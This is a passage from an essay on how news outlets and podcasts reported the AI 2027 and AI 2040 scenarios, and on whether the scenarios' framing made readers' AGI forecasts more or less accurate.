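The AI Futures Project called AI 2040 a recommendation, and at least one prominent news article presented it that way. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the first news article about the scenario, was based on early access. It describes the scenario as a prescription, explains the proposed deal between the United States and China, and quotes Kokotajlo's defense of making good recommendations that the audience will probably ignore. The article makes clear that the AI Futures Project did not expect governments to delay superintelligence until 2040.

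Axios reported only the verified slowdown, though, and mentioned neither the four alternatives nor the odds. The authors gave their own proposal a 15% chance or less. Axios did report that the plan faced a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China, but not which path the authors considered most likely. It also said the researchers believe people can't stave off superintelligence, only slow it down, although one of the five branches is a global halt.

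The same article describes AI 2027 no better, calling it a report "predicting dire outcomes". Longer formats left more room for the branches. Kokotajlo explained the five policies to Lawfare and discussed the odds with 80,000 Hours. So the people most likely to learn that AI 2040 has five branches were those willing to spend an hour or more on it.

The two scenarios may have been covered differently partly because of how news is usually written. "Group calls for slowdown" and "expert predicts disaster" are both ordinary headlines. There is no equally familiar way to report a story that its authors consider one of the likelier of many unlikely futures, and AI 2027 was reported as a prediction of disaster. One article is too little evidence to establish this, but other writers could test it by checking whether news stories describe recommendations as recommendations more often than they describe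 scenarios as scenarios.

### Moving people in the right direction

Lifland defended AI 2027's effect on its readers, telling AXRP that many who fixated on the year had still moved in the right direction because they now believed that AGI could come soon. He thought that people who entered AI safety through the scenario probably understood the danger more clearly than if they had learned about it elsewhere. The team had chosen a story partly because it expected a concrete account to feel more real than an abstract argument and to hold people's attention to the end.

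This defence is strongest on timing. Todd found that most forecasters expected too little from AI. Someone who had never considered that AGI might arrive before 2040 probably became more accurate after reading a story set in 2027, even if they remembered only the year.

However, a reader can move in the direction Lifland wanted and still become less accurate by moving too far. If the standard is Kokotajlo's 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, a reader who starts at 2% is off by 18 percentage points. Moving to 15% after reading the scenario reduces the error to 5 points, but moving to 60% increases it to 40, more than twice the original error.

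The defence is weaker for the endings. Readers who had assumed that AI was harmless may have gained from a vivid account of how it could kill them. But if they came away thinking that AI 2027 predicted extinction, they took from it a more pessimistic view than its authors held. Readers who already expected extinction would have needed the slowdown ending more than the race ending.

A belief tied to one date is also easy to lose. Someone who worried about AI because of the title could have read in January 2026 that the expert had moved the predicted end of humanity to a later date, and stopped worrying. By November, the same expert thought AI would probably surpass the best human researchers within about a year. Someone who had instead remembered a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would have had less reason to relax in January, and could have raised that number in November without thinking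 the authors had changed their story twice.
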